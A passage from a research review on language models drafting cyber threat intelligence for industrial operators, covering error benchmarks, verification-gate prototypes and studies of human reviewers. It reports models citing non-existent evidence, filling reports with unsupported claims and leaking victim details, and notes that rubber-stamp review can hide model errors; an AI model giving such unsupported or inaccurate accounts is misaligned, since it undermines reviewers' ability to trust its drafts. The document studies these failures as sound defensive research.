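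Contradictory knowledge, where sources disagree or an old report conflicts with a recent one, was more common, at 36% and 26%. It makes the model's answer unstable. One agent that combined several feeds on the same incident attributed it to two groups, TA577 and TA551. Either answer might have matched a source, so corroboration would be needed to tell which was correct.

The remaining type, constrained generalisation, is a failure to cope with new threats. For example, an agent responding to the exploitation of an email vulnerability gave advice about Cobalt Strike, a well-known attack tool, although the attackers had switched to a newer one. The error rates were 34% for general-purpose models and 31% for the agents, so specialisation hardly helped. On one subtype, previously unseen attack patterns, the agents did worse than the general-purpose models (28% against 22%).

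One case can involve several failures, so these percentages can't be added to get a total error rate. The dataset also mixes report reading with threat hunting, exam-style questions and software repair, so they aren't error rates for threat reports alone. But the weakness with new threats is a bad sign for industrial sites. Public reports describe far fewer attacks on controllers than on office computers, so a model that relies on familiar patterns will probably rely on patterns from office attacks.

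### What has improved in 2026

Technique mapping appears to have improved most. *Towards Effective Identification of Attack Techniques in Cyber Threat Intelligence Reports* (Nguyen, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) found that three versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023, averaged 9% to 24% precision on six reports of under 500 words each. In October 2026, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues ran 26 models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads threat reports, searches logs and writes a detection rule (*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*). They compared the techniques named in each rule with an answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol had 83% precision and 73% recall, and Claude Opus 5 had 62% precision and 85% recall.

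Part of that gain comes from an easier test. The answer key lists a single technique for 38 of the 50 tasks, whereas an article in Microsoft's benchmark can describe many. Garg and colleagues also used language models as judges and accepted a technique that matched in substance even if its identifier was wrong. In practice, software acts on the identifier. Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026) note in *Minerva* that even small errors in it can break later automation or spread false intelligence.

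The differences between models within this one test are easier to interpret. On F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, the best model scored 0.79 and the small GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.06. This gap matters to a utility that keeps its data on its own premises and picks a small model to fit its hardware. The utility could get better results in-house with the top-scoring model, which its developer publishes for others to run, but that model is very large.

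Better mapping did not guarantee a good detection rule, and neither did checking that the query returned results. In 90% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 had tested its final query, or one that selected the same data, and seen it return results. Its score for finding the right log entries was still 0.50, and the best of the 26 models scored 0.68.

Omission is still a serious weakness in model drafts. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2 on logs from 45 malware samples run in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. Human analysts had labelled 1,472 indicators in the logs. The models found between 25% and 31% of them, and 51% to 78% of what they reported was right. On average, a log contained about 33 indicators and a model returned about ten. The models tended to report values that looked malicious and skip ordinary-looking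 ones, such as files the malware had altered inside a legitimate program's folder.

These scores aren't comparable with Microsoft's, because a raw log with thousands of events is much harder to search than an article that lists its indicators. Many of the missed indicators were near-duplicates. The researchers also counted an item only if it appeared in at least two of three runs, which probably lowered the share found. A utility should expect many omissions when it gives a model logs from its own incident, and fewer when it gives the model written advisories.

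From the same logs, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 227 of 254 techniques and added 161 that the labels did not support. GLM 5.2 identified 186 and added 74. Their overall scores were almost equal, but a reviewer would mainly have to strike out false claims with Opus 4.8 and would more often have to notice missing techniques with GLM 5.2.

Formatting is no longer much of a problem. All three models wrote valid STIX files that contained every technique and indicator they had been given. The links between those items were less reliable. For four intrusions, the findings supported 38 links, but GPT-5.5's files contained 67 and GLM 5.2's contained 73. Claude Opus 4.8's contained 48, of which 34 were right. Some files tied a hash to the wrong program, or a program to a technique that the attackers had not used it for. Software that checks the format would not catch any of these errors.

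A draft meant for other organisations can also reveal details that identify the victim. Vasan and colleagues planted 92 such details about a fictional victim in four incident reports. When they told the models to keep the reports useful, GPT-5.5 left in ten of the details and Claude Opus 4.8 left in eight. When they told the models to put privacy first, Opus 4.8 removed all 92, but GPT-5.5 also removed 50 harmless values. To catch a leak, a reviewer has to know which machine names and addresses belong to the victim and which to the attacker.

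### What is known for industrial systems

SECURE, an older benchmark that Bhusal and colleagues published in 2024, did focus on industrial control systems. It tested whether models could extract and reason about security knowledge, such as ATT&CK entries and vulnerability records. According to Chen and colleagues, it covered neither triage nor the extraction of indicators, so its scores don't measure the error rate of a drafted report. Newer models have also long since replaced the ones it tested.

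Newer industrial work addresses tasks other than reading threat reports or advisories. *CritBench* (2026) tested five models on 81 digital-substation tasks that required them to interpret industrial protocols and interact with a running system. These tasks correspond to entries in ATT&CK for ICS. *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS* (2026) proposes a way to assign techniques to security observations from a digital twin, a virtual copy of a plant.

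The second study does show how fine the distinctions in the industrial catalogue can be. Under the heading of unauthorised messages, one technique covers false commands to a device and another covers false reports of the plant's state. An advisory may say only that attackers "sent messages to the controller". If a model picks the wrong technique, the SOC may look for commands that were never sent while operators trust a forged tank level. Models still struggle to decide which techniques the evidence supports in office IT, and there is little reason to expect them to do better with industrial techniques.

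None of these tests scored human-written ICS advisories on the same tasks, so a utility deciding whether to use a model can't tell from them how often people make such mistakes. Experts do make mistakes, including those who write answer keys. Garg and colleagues examined 16 log tables where the benchmark's own reference query had found nothing, and their judges found the attack in nine of them. At Microsoft, an expert reviewing a draft from the company's Threat Research Agent admitted that the agent had found a default blank password that the expert had missed in several articles. A model's error rate is a reason to check its drafts, but it doesn't show that people's drafts would contain fewer errors.

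### Which errors the tests can reach

The table sorts the errors by what a reviewer needs to detect them. It keeps the three earlier classes and adds rows for omissions and for sources that are inaccurate or conflicting.

| Error in the draft | Class | What would expose it | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique number paired with the wrong name | Visible in the text | Looking up the number, which software can do | Chen and colleagues |
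| Commit identifier reported as a file hash | Misreports the source | Reading the passage around the string | Chen and colleagues |
| Vulnerability taken from a different campaign | Misreports the source | Reading enough of the report to know which campaign it means | Mezzi and colleagues |
| Unsupported technique or link | Misreports the source | Tracing the claim to its evidence | Vasan and colleagues |
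| Missing indicator or vulnerability | Omission | Starting from the source instead of the draft | Mezzi and colleagues; Vasan and colleagues |
| Outdated or disputed claim | Source is wrong or in conflict | A second, independent source | Meng and colleagues |
| Advice that would cut a connection the plant needs | Wrong about the plant | Site traffic and a control engineer | None of these tests |

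Most of the errors that the benchmarks measured cannot be found by reading the draft alone, so proofreading adds little. Reviewers' time is better spent checking the draft against its source.

The benchmarks can't test for errors about a particular plant because their answer keys come from articles, logs and expert labels, none of which describes one. A draft that correctly reports attacks through port 502 would earn full marks for extraction even if following its recommendation would cut a waterworks' control room off from the pumps. To score that recommendation, researchers would need the site's inventory, a record of its normal traffic and an engineer's judgement of what each connection does. Utilities have good reason to keep such material private. Researchers could avoid that problem by using a fictional plant with a complete set of documents, provided control engineers helped write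 the answer key.

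## Prototype evidence: how verification gates are built and what they filter

A verification gate can help a person compare a draft with its source and with the plant by choosing which items they must see and putting the evidence next to those items. CG-CTI, a prototype for critical infrastructure, tries to do both. A consortium that includes Romania's national cybersecurity directorate described it in October 2026. The consortium tested it on malware run on Windows and never connected it to a working firewall, so the results show how such a gate can be built but not how well it would protect a plant.

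### How CG-CTI decides what software may act on

*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (Kekatos, Curcă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from observed malware behaviour instead of written advisories. Its evidence comes from CAPEv2, a sandbox that records what a suspicious program does, including which addresses it contacts and which files it drops. Ordinary code converts each record into STIX objects without a language model, so a model can't invent an address or report a harmless string as a file hash at this step.

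The objects go into a shared database that also receives data from intrusion detection sensors and vulnerability scanners. If the sandbox and a network sensor report the same domain, the database merges the reports into one entry with two sources.

CG-CTI then looks at three properties of each object. Provenance is how directly the source observed it. A behaviour the malware showed in the sandbox ranks high, and an address it merely contacted ranks low. Corroboration is the number of sources other than the sandbox that report the same object. Durability separates short-lived indicators, such as hashes and addresses, from longer-lasting behaviours.

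| Evidence for the object | Status | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source besides the sandbox | Corroborated | Software may act on it automatically |
| Sandbox only, but a behaviour or something directly witnessed | Attested | An analyst reviews it |
| Sandbox only, and a simple indicator with weak provenance | Observed | The system keeps it as context and never acts on it |

Every object gets exactly one status, which the system recalculates each time someone opens the object. More evidence can raise the status but never lower it. Kekatos and colleagues require a second source before any automatic action because attackers can evade a single sensor. They describe the cut-off points as defaults that operators should tune.

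The rule lets the best-confirmed objects skip analyst review, so no human checks a harmful mistake that has a second source. It also doesn't account for what the plant needs. Suppose a threat feed lists an internet address that a pump manufacturer also uses for remote maintenance. The listing makes the address eligible for automatic blocking, and the utility's need for it doesn't change that, because none of the three properties records legitimate use. Likewise, many sources could confirm that attackers use port 502 without showing that the pumps need it.

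The second source can be quite weak. CG-CTI looks up file hashes in MalwareBazaar and network indicators in ThreatFox, two open feeds to which security researchers contribute. A single match is enough, even if the feed and the sandbox give different malware family names. Those names matched in only 31% of the cases that had labels. A match therefore confirms that somebody reported the object, but not what it does. An attacker who got a harmless address into ThreatFox could make it eligible for blocking, a risk that Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge. They consider a match from another sensor more robust than a match from one feed.

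### The citation check

The language model runs after the rule and cannot change an object's status. The team used Qwen2.5-14B, a small model that runs on the operator's own computers. It receives a list of the STIX objects, each with an identifier and a status, but not the raw sandbox record. It then writes a report covering the malware's behaviour, its likely impact and the recommended countermeasures. Each statement in the report must cite the identifiers of the objects that support it.

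Software then compares the citations with the list. If every cited identifier exists, the statement counts as grounded and goes to the analyst. If the statement cites nothing, it still goes to the analyst, labelled as unsupported. If any cited identifier doesn't exist, the software deletes the statement. The analyst accepts, edits or rejects the resulting report, and the system stores that decision with the report.

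Like any citation check, this one doesn't compare a sentence's meaning with its source, so a sentence claiming that the malware steals email passwords would pass if it cited an object for an unrelated IP address. Kekatos and colleagues had an analyst briefly review the grounded statements, and the analyst found no unsupported claims. They don't present this as a full study, which would need several reviewers and a measure of how often those reviewers agreed. The review also doesn't show how many errors an analyst would catch in normal use.

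Deleting statements may also remove true ones. A sentence with one valid citation and one invalid one is deleted entirely, and the analyst never learns that it existed. Showing such sentences with the invalid citation crossed out would let the analyst decide, but would add to the reading.

### One sample from start to finish

Kekatos and colleagues trace one sample of AgentTesla, a program that steals information, through the whole system. The sandbox ran it for 160 seconds. The conversion code produced 28 objects: the file itself, 15 addresses, domains or URLs, and 12 ATT&CK techniques such as collecting email and finding credentials in files.

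MalwareBazaar listed the file's hash, so it was labeled "corroborated" and became eligible for automatic blocking. The techniques were labeled "attested" and went to the analyst. The addresses that appeared only in the sandbox were labeled "observed" and kept as context.

The malware's contacts included the server that received the stolen data. Kekatos and colleagues mention a second source only for the file hash, so the server apparently stayed as context as well. Yet a defender would probably want to block that server more than anything else on the list, since a slightly altered copy of the malware has a new hash but may send its data to the same place. The status measures how many sources observed something and how, so an analyst who read it as a ranking of danger would underrate the server.

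The model wrote 16 statements about the sample. Fifteen cited an existing object, one cited nothing, and none cited an invented object. The analyst therefore received a short report with one warning label, which is close to the best result this design can produce.

### Results on 35 samples

Most samples produced much poorer reports. The team ran 35 samples from seven malware families and obtained 489 objects, all valid STIX. Of these, 48 (9.8%) were eligible for automatic action, but 34 of the 48 were file hashes found in MalwareBazaar, where the team had downloaded all its samples, so those matches were almost certain. Only the other 14, which matched entries in ThreatFox, were independently confirmed. They make up 2.9% of all objects, or about 11% of the 133 addresses and domains that the system looked up.

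All 48 confirmations came from the two feeds, so the test didn't show how often an operator's own sensors would provide confirmation. Each lookup discloses a hash or an address to the organisation that runs the feeds. An operator can turn the lookups off, but doing so in this test would have left nothing eligible for automatic action.

The published results don't divide the other 441 objects between review and context. The samples averaged 6.3 techniques each, which suggests that roughly 220 objects would have gone to an analyst. An analyst could manage about six objects for one sample, but a busy SOC may analyse many samples in a day.

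The rule held back 441 of the 489 objects, or 90%, which shows that it is selective. This is not a catch rate, because nobody determined which of the objects were wrong or would have been harmful to act on, and Kekatos and colleagues don't claim that the 441 were false. Measuring how well the rule selects would require an answer key.

The model wrote 437 statements about the 35 samples:

| Result of the citation check | Statements | Share of all 437 | Share of the 384 delivered |
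|---|---|---|---|
| Cited existing evidence | 121 | 27.7% | 31.5% |
| Cited nothing, delivered with a label | 263 | 60.2% | 68.5% |
| Cited non-existent evidence, deleted | 53 | 12.1% | – |

The team stresses that no invented reference reached the analyst, but the design guarantees this because the software deletes every statement that contains one. In the reports the analyst did receive, about two statements in three had no stated support. Analysts may stop noticing a warning that appears on most sentences, and those who take it seriously have to trace seven or eight statements per sample by hand.

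An unsupported statement may still be correct. The objects describe what the malware did, so a sentence about likely impact or countermeasures may have nothing to cite. A citation check built on evidence about the attacker will therefore probably help least with the recommended action, which is the part of the draft that could stop a pump if a plant acts on it.

The unsupported and deleted statements came mostly from the 24 samples that produced the least evidence. For the 11 samples with the most evidence, 79% of statements cited an existing object. The model evidently filled its reports even when it had little to describe. An operator could avoid many of the unsupported and deleted statements by not asking for a written report when the sandbox has found almost nothing. A more recent model might also cite its evidence better, but nobody has published a rerun of this test with one.

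The test conditions were far from those at an industrial site. The samples were common Windows malware, including password stealers, remote access tools and cryptocurrency miners. Malware written for a particular controller may do little in a sandbox without that controller, and a sandbox can't record behaviour it doesn't trigger. Attackers who only change controller passwords, as at the US water utilities, may leave no malware sample to analyse. The team also never carried out an automatic action. Its dashboard had no login, so an operator would have to add one before relying on a record of who approved a report.

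### Checking a draft against outside databases

Microsoft's Threat Research Agent starts from written articles, which is closer to how a utility handles advisories. Given one article, it searches the web and private databases for others on the same incident, filters the results with a language model and drafts a report. Other software then compares the draft's technical details with outside sources such as VirusTotal, a service that collects scan results for files and addresses. Microsoft's analysts use the agent in their daily work, and its developers use the analysts' corrections to improve the model's instructions.

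In the agent's drafts that Chen and colleagues print, each indicator comes with a publication date, a link to its source and the result of the VirusTotal lookup. Each technique has a confidence level and a one-sentence reason. Even a bad reason can help a reviewer spot an error. In a draft about attacks on Ivanti network devices, the agent listed "Indicator Removal on Host" with high confidence, reasoning that the attackers had changed firewall rules and made a drive writable in order to install malware. Installing malware isn't removing traces, so a reviewer can see the mismatch in seconds without opening the source. The technique number and confidence level alone would not have revealed it.

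The same draft included four file hashes. VirusTotal confirmed one, and the draft listed the other three as not in VirusTotal's database. That label is better than "unverified", which suggests that the hashes failed a test. Files from a new attack are often missing from such databases, so a gate that deleted every unlisted hash would remove the newest warnings first. Files from attacks on industrial equipment are probably missing more often, because fewer people encounter them.

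Microsoft's experts liked that the draft presented an uncertain attribution as a suspicion. One expert was surprised that it took details of the vulnerability from a third party instead of CISA, and could notice this only because the draft named its sources. On another case, the feedback was that the agent had pulled in too much material.

Chen and colleagues write that the agent raised the precision of extracted indicators by 26 percentage points, but their results table shows gains of 2 to 5 points, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, precision rose from 82% to 85%. If errors are independent, the chance that a draft with ten indicators contains at least one error fell only from 86% to 80%. Extraction took 2,286 seconds with the agent, compared with 580 without it.

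For ATT&CK techniques, o3-mini gained the most in precision, from 35% to 42%, but recall fell slightly for all four models. A reviewer would therefore have fewer false techniques to remove from the agent's drafts but slightly more missing ones to find. The written passages improved more. The accuracy score for GPT-4o's accounts of the attackers, graded by a language model, rose from 1.5 to 2.7 out of 5, which is still poor.

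### Judging the source before using it

*LRCTI* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is meant to assess whether a threat report is credible at the first stage, when sources are chosen. It was built on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, but its sequence of steps would work with any model.

The system first reduces the report to a short claim. It then searches a collection of security texts for relevant paragraphs, picks the sentences most relevant to the claim, and has the model label the claim "credible", "not credible" or "not enough information". The model also produces a confidence score, which the software multiplies by 0.7 because language models tend to be overconfident. If the label is "not enough information" or the reduced score is below 50%, the system rewrites the claim and searches again, so the original score must be at least about 71% to end the search. Accuracy improved for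 up to three rounds and then levelled off, possibly because later rounds brought in less relevant text.

On threat reports labelled as credible or not, LRCTI identified 96.5% of the false reports and 83.3% of the true ones. In the terms used for human gates, that is a catch rate of 96.5% and a false rejection rate of 16.7%. If 20 of 100 reports were false, it would stop about 19 of them, along with 13 of the 80 true reports. A water utility would find it hard to accept losing those 13 warnings, so a system like this is better suited to sending reports to a person than to discarding them.

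The dataset's labels depend partly on how reliable the source was, so a system can do well by recognising familiar outlets. A false claim from a respected vendor would be a harder test. The final scoring also allows only two answers. Tang and colleagues use "not enough information" only to start another search, although after the last round it would be a good reason to hand the report to an analyst.

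In a test of whether LRCTI's evidence helps people, eight university students judged 40 claims, with three minutes for each, using evidence from either LRCTI or an older system. Their F1 score was 0.82 with LRCTI's evidence and 0.76 with the older system's. No group judged the claims without evidence, so the study doesn't show how much either system helped. The students agreed with LRCTI's own verdict 82% of the time, which could mean that the evidence informed them or merely persuaded them.

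### Allowing the model to be uncertain

Many designs force a model to choose between "threat" and "no threat". *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) describes a system that can also answer "uncertain". The system investigates an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour". One call to the model chooses searches to run on the logs, another summarises the results, and a third gives the verdict. If the evidence is too thin, the third call can request one more round of searches.

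The researchers used two half-hour sets of logs from the same web server, one recorded during an attack and one during a quiet period. They ran each of four models 100 times on each set.

| Model | Attack logs: malicious / benign / uncertain | Quiet logs: malicious / benign / uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |
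| Gemma 3 27B | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |

GPT-5-mini caught the attack in every run but never cleared the quiet logs, so it would have passed every false alarm to an analyst. Qwen3 cleared 85 of its 100 quiet runs and labeled the attack benign three times. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed attack could do and how many alerts the analysts can handle. A plant with few alerts and dangerous equipment could reasonably prefer GPT-5-mini.

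The 100 runs all used the same logs, so these percentages describe repeated verdicts on one attack, not error rates across different attacks. Gemma's four benign verdicts show that its answer can change when it is given the same logs again. This is a reason for a gate to run a model more than once and send the alert to a person when the answers differ. The study tested no human reviewers, and its single scenario was an attack on a web server with many failed logins, which is easier to recognise than a slow drift in a sensor reading.

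Letting the models answer "uncertain" also did little when they lacked evidence. When the researchers gave them only the alert and a short overview of the logs, none of the four models identified the attack in any run. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini nearly always answered "uncertain", but Gemma called the attack benign all 100 times.

### Queues and staged releases

Cisco runs a review queue in production, though for attacks on AI systems and not for attacks on plants. As Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model*, describe it, software collects new papers and security articles every night and gives each a priority from 0 to 5:

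P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the AI models it affects, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easily attackers and defenders can use the finding. The system sends reports that score above a threshold to the analysts and archives the rest.

Source credibility counts as much as the attack technique in this formula. If T is 5 and both M and E are 3, a report scores 4.3 if it comes from the most credible kind of source (S = 5) but 3.0 if it comes from a doubtful one (S = 1). With a threshold of 3.5, nobody would read the second report. The doubtful source might be an anonymous post about the exact controller a utility uses.

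When an analyst opens a report from the queue, a language model writes a first draft. The analyst compares it with the original source, checks whether a new detection rule would block legitimate use, and considers how the rule would affect customers' work. Swanda and colleagues call this human judgement crucial but don't measure how many errors the analysts find.

Cisco's second safeguard is its release process, which doesn't depend on the analyst being right. Before a new rule goes live, software runs it against a large store of past inputs and reports what it would newly block. The rule then moves to a test environment and finally to customers a few at a time. Cisco keeps earlier versions available, so it can switch back at once. It can also run a new version in shadow mode, in which the version processes real traffic but its decisions have no effect.

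Shadow mode would suit the port 502 recommendation well. The utility could leave the port open and have the inner firewall log everything the rule would have blocked. Within minutes, the log would fill with readings from the pumps, and the mistake would be obvious even to an analyst with no experience of pumping stations. The trial has to last long enough to capture rarely used connections, though. A link to a backup pump that starts only in a drought might carry no commands for months, and a week of logs would make it look unnecessary. A control engineer still has to identify which connections are rarely used but necessary.

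### What industrial vendors promise

Vendors of OT security products say that people stay in charge. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, says that whoever is responsible for protecting a site "must own the final decision" when using its AI assistant, EmberAI. Dragos' *What If Every Cybersecurity Analyst Had Ten Years of OT Experience?* calls human judgement essential for the foreseeable future.

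EmberAI is meant to connect threat intelligence with a site's own equipment, vulnerabilities and network activity, according to Help Net Security's *Dragos unveils OT-native AI to help critical infrastructure teams prioritize threats faster*. None of the research prototypes above does this for the recommended action, so the feature would fill a gap if it works, but the announcement contains no test results. Dragos also promises that analysts at every level of experience will be able to act with the confidence of an OT expert. Leaving the final decision to a human helps only if that person has the means to disagree. The added confidence could weaken this check, because an inexperienced analyst who feels like an expert has less reason to call the control engineer.

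### What the reviewer should see

Together, the prototypes and the port 502 case suggest what a reviewer needs on the screen. The table shows an example of such a screen for the invented water utility.

| Shown to the reviewer | Entry for the port 502 draft | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | The advisory's own wording, which recommends searching logs for suspicious traffic on the port | Software, copied from the advisory |
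| Confidence | Strong support for the claim that attackers use the port; no source for the recommendation to block it | Corroboration and citation checks |
| Affected equipment | The operator screen and each pumping station, with the date of the last Modbus traffic on each link | Recorded site traffic and the inventory |
| Consequence of acting | On the internet-facing firewall, probably none for the pumps; on the inner firewall, no readings and no commands | Control engineer |
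| Consequence of waiting | Small if nobody can reach the controllers from the internet; otherwise attackers may take them over | SOC analyst, after checking exposure |

The confidence entry scores the fact about the attackers separately from the advice. The fact is well supported, but the advice is the model's own, and a single average score would hide that difference. The source passage has to be the original text because the model's paraphrase could repeat the error that the reviewer is looking for.

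Reviewers should see the consequences of approving and of rejecting side by side. A reviewer who sees only the risks of approving has an easy reason to reject everything, including the warning that matters. In this case, seeing both would probably lead them to limit the block to the internet-facing firewall.

If a language model wrote all five entries, the reviewer would be checking one model draft against another. Recorded traffic is a better source for the affected equipment. A control engineer could cover the consequences of acting by describing each important connection once, in advance, so that the description is ready when an urgent advisory arrives while the engineer is off duty.

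## Experimental evidence: how well reviewers find errors

Even a well-designed screen helps only if the reader notices what is wrong, and researchers have rarely tested that with threat intelligence. In *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations*, Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies, most of which dealt with collecting and analysing information and few with verifying it. Only one system built for such work had a measured rate of invented content, which was 4% under favourable conditions. They still recommend that analysts keep responsibility for verification. They may well be right, but their recommendation relies most on the step that has been studied least.

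### Labelling indicators with and without a model

*Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing a verification gate for threat reports. Its system, LANCE, uses pattern-matching software to find every string in a report that looks like an IP address, domain, URL or file hash. GPT-4o then reads the report in overlapping segments, labels each string as an indicator of compromise or as harmless, and gives a reason. The analyst sees the original report with the strings boxed in red or green, can hover over a box to read the reason, and can change the label.

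The researchers recruited five junior analysts, all PhD students in cybersecurity, and one senior analyst with seven years of experience in threat hunting. They split 50 public threat reports into two sets of 25, similar in length and in the number and types of indicators. Two juniors labelled each report independently. They saw the strings highlighted in a neutral blue and labelled them unaided for one set, and saw the model's labels and reasons for the other. They could not consult outside sources for either set.

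Froudakis and colleagues called a report disputed if the model and the two junior analysts disagreed on any string in it. The senior analyst then relabelled the whole report. The final labels became PRISM, a dataset of 1,774 indicators. The table compares LANCE's labels, before any human correction, with PRISM.

| Type | Malicious | Harmless | LANCE's precision | LANCE's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
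| IP address | 155 | 3 | 100% | 96.8% |
| File hash | 709 | 4 | 99.6% | 100% |
| URL | 256 | 110 | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| Domain | 281 | 256 | 87.8% | 95.0% |

Nearly half of the dataset consists of hashes and IP addresses, and all but seven of those 871 items are malicious. Someone who marked them all as malicious without reading the report would be right 99% of the time. Overall scores therefore overstate how well both the model and the analysts perform, and the domains and URLs require most of the judgement.

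On the 25 reports the juniors worked on unaided, LANCE's overall precision and recall were both 98%, about the same as the juniors'. Froudakis and colleagues show the juniors' scores only in a chart, but their text gives the differences. LANCE's precision was 1.4 points higher overall and 5.3 points higher for domains, and its recall for URLs was 6.9 points higher. The juniors' precision was therefore roughly 97% overall and 91% for domains. They missed about 8% of the malicious URLs, while LANCE missed about 1%.

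When the juniors could see the model's labels, they achieved a higher overall F1 score than LANCE. Their mean and median times per report both fell by 43%, and disputed reports fell from 15 of 25 to 9. Froudakis and colleagues conclude that the assistance made the juniors both faster and more accurate.

The time saving is better supported than the gain in accuracy, although the students apparently labelled the unaided half first, so practice may explain part of the saving. The gain in accuracy was measured by comparing two different sets of reports, which were not equally hard for the model. Judging from the published figures, LANCE wrongly marked about 7 harmless domains as malicious in the unaided half and about 30 in the assisted half.

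Froudakis and colleagues attribute the weaker domain score to legitimate websites that attackers had taken over. The senior analyst counted the malicious page as an indicator but not the site's whole domain, whereas LANCE counted both. The researchers consider either answer defensible, depending on how the indicators are used. If a waterworks blocked the whole domain of its pump manufacturer, for example, its engineers would also lose access to manuals and software updates.

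Those 30 or so domains are also evidence in the reviewers' favour. PRISM lists them as harmless although the model had marked them malicious, so somebody must have overruled the model. The results don't show how often a junior analyst did this and how often the senior analyst did.

### Why fewer disputes need not mean better review

The fall from 15 disputed reports to 9 could mean that the model's reasons helped the juniors agree on the right answer, or that they copied the same wrong one. The study can't separate these explanations, because the senior analyst saw only the disputed reports.

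In the unaided half, 10 reports were undisputed. The juniors had not seen the model's labels, so agreement between all three was decent evidence that a label was right. In the assisted half, 16 reports were undisputed, but the juniors had seen the model's labels before agreeing with them. If the model made an error in one of those 16 reports and both juniors accepted it, the error entered PRISM as the correct answer, and the scoring counted all three as right.

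If both juniors had approved every label without reading anything, there would have been no disputes and no work for the senior analyst. The model and the juniors would all have scored 100%, the time saved would have been far greater than 43%, and the review would have looked perfect on every measure in the study. The nine disputes show that this did not happen, but the assisted scores are probably still somewhat too high.

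The senior analyst would have solved the problem by labeling all 50 reports without seeing anyone else's answers or, with less work, by labeling a random sample of the undisputed ones the same way. A SOC that monitors its own review gate can have the same problem, since a low correction rate may mean that the drafts are good or that the reviewers are inattentive.

The study also doesn't report the juniors' catch rate for LANCE's wrong labels. It provides little evidence about omissions, because the juniors judged only the strings that the software had found. Such omissions were probably rare, since the pattern-matching tool missed only 9 of 517 confirmed indicators in a separate check on ten reports. But the tool works so well because hashes and IP addresses have fixed formats. Pattern matching would not reveal that a draft has left out the third pumping station, or that its advice suits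 an office better than a plant.

For an industrial site, the study supports only the claim that people with security training can check a good model's list of addresses and hashes against the source in about half the time it takes them to label the list alone. Participants did not judge ATT&CK techniques or recommendations, and nobody tested the juniors with a worse model. When Froudakis and colleagues ran LANCE with Llama 3.3, it found only 35% of the malicious URLs in the same 25 unaided reports, so a SOC that picks a weaker model would give its reviewers a much harder job.

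### Tests with fabricated reports

In another kind of experiment, people try to tell genuine threat intelligence from fabricated texts, and they do poorly. *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (Ranade, Piplai and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment. Ten security professionals and threat hunters, with an average of 15 years' experience, each judged 56 short texts, half of them fabricated, without being able to look anything up.

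The reviewers judged 220 of the 280 fabricated texts to be true, so they caught only 21%. They also rejected 74 of the 280 genuine texts, or 26%. The paper gives an overall accuracy of 36.8%, but its counts work out at 47.5%. A review step with these error rates would slightly increase the share of false reports. If 20% of incoming reports were false, 21% of those that passed would be false, because the reviewers would reject genuine reports slightly more often than fabricated ones.

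In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) repeated the exercise with 11 students and 10 analysts, who each judged 100 texts. Mean accuracy was 49.95%. The participants took 57% of the generated texts for genuine and 43% of the genuine ones for generated, as they would have by guessing with a slight lean towards "genuine". The analysts recognised genuine texts more reliably than the students did, but eight of the ten still accepted at least half of the generated ones. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025), a University of New South Wales study, likewise found that annotators could not distinguish generated from genuine intelligence, whatever their background in computing.

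We can learn less about verification gates from these experiments than we might expect from their numbers. Pietrzak and colleagues asked participants who had written a text, not whether it was true. Reviewers at a gate for model drafts already know that a model wrote the text, so recognizing machine prose would not help them. More importantly, the 2021 participants had nothing to check the texts against. A reviewer who can compare the draft with the advisory has a different and easier task. The tests do show that experienced people cannot judge threat intelligence just by reading it, which agrees with the benchmark evidence that most errors cannot be seen in the text.

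Participants in the study by Pietrzak and colleagues also tended to reject genuine texts that contained unfamiliar names or few technical details. A real warning about an obscure controller may well have both features, and a SOC analyst used to threats to office systems would find it stranger than a controls engineer would.

Automated checkers have a related weakness. Janku, Xiao and Caris (2025), in *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, describe VeraCTI, which searches for independent sources, looks up indicators in outside databases and estimates how likely a report is to be false. They tested it on 50 genuine reports, 50 invented by language models and 50 genuine reports with some details altered. VeraCTI correctly identified 96% of the invented reports but only 78% of the altered ones.

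The lower figure is more relevant to model drafts because a draft based on a real advisory resembles an altered report. Such a draft is seldom completely invented, and more often it is correct apart from a wrong number, a misread instruction or an added recommendation. When most of the content matches outside sources, reviewers can miss the part that doesn't.

VeraCTI also failed to recognise 12% of the genuine reports. These often described new threats that other sources had not yet covered, or contained few indicators. Early warnings about industrial equipment often fit that description, so a plant that finds no corroboration should call the vendor before concluding that a report is false.

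### Help on routine tasks, trouble on hard ones

A reviewer's job includes deciding what to do about a report as well as checking it. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, studied such decisions in two focus groups of master's students. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. All worked through two easy, two medium and two hard tasks on subjects such as phishing, password strength, suspicious logins and defences against different kinds of attack.

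The supported group did better on the routine tasks. The largest gap was on a legitimate message that looked like phishing, which 88% of the supported group recognised as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group. The model mainly reduced false rejections. The supported students also ranked passwords more accurately and favoured proportionate responses to an incident, such as isolating the affected machines.

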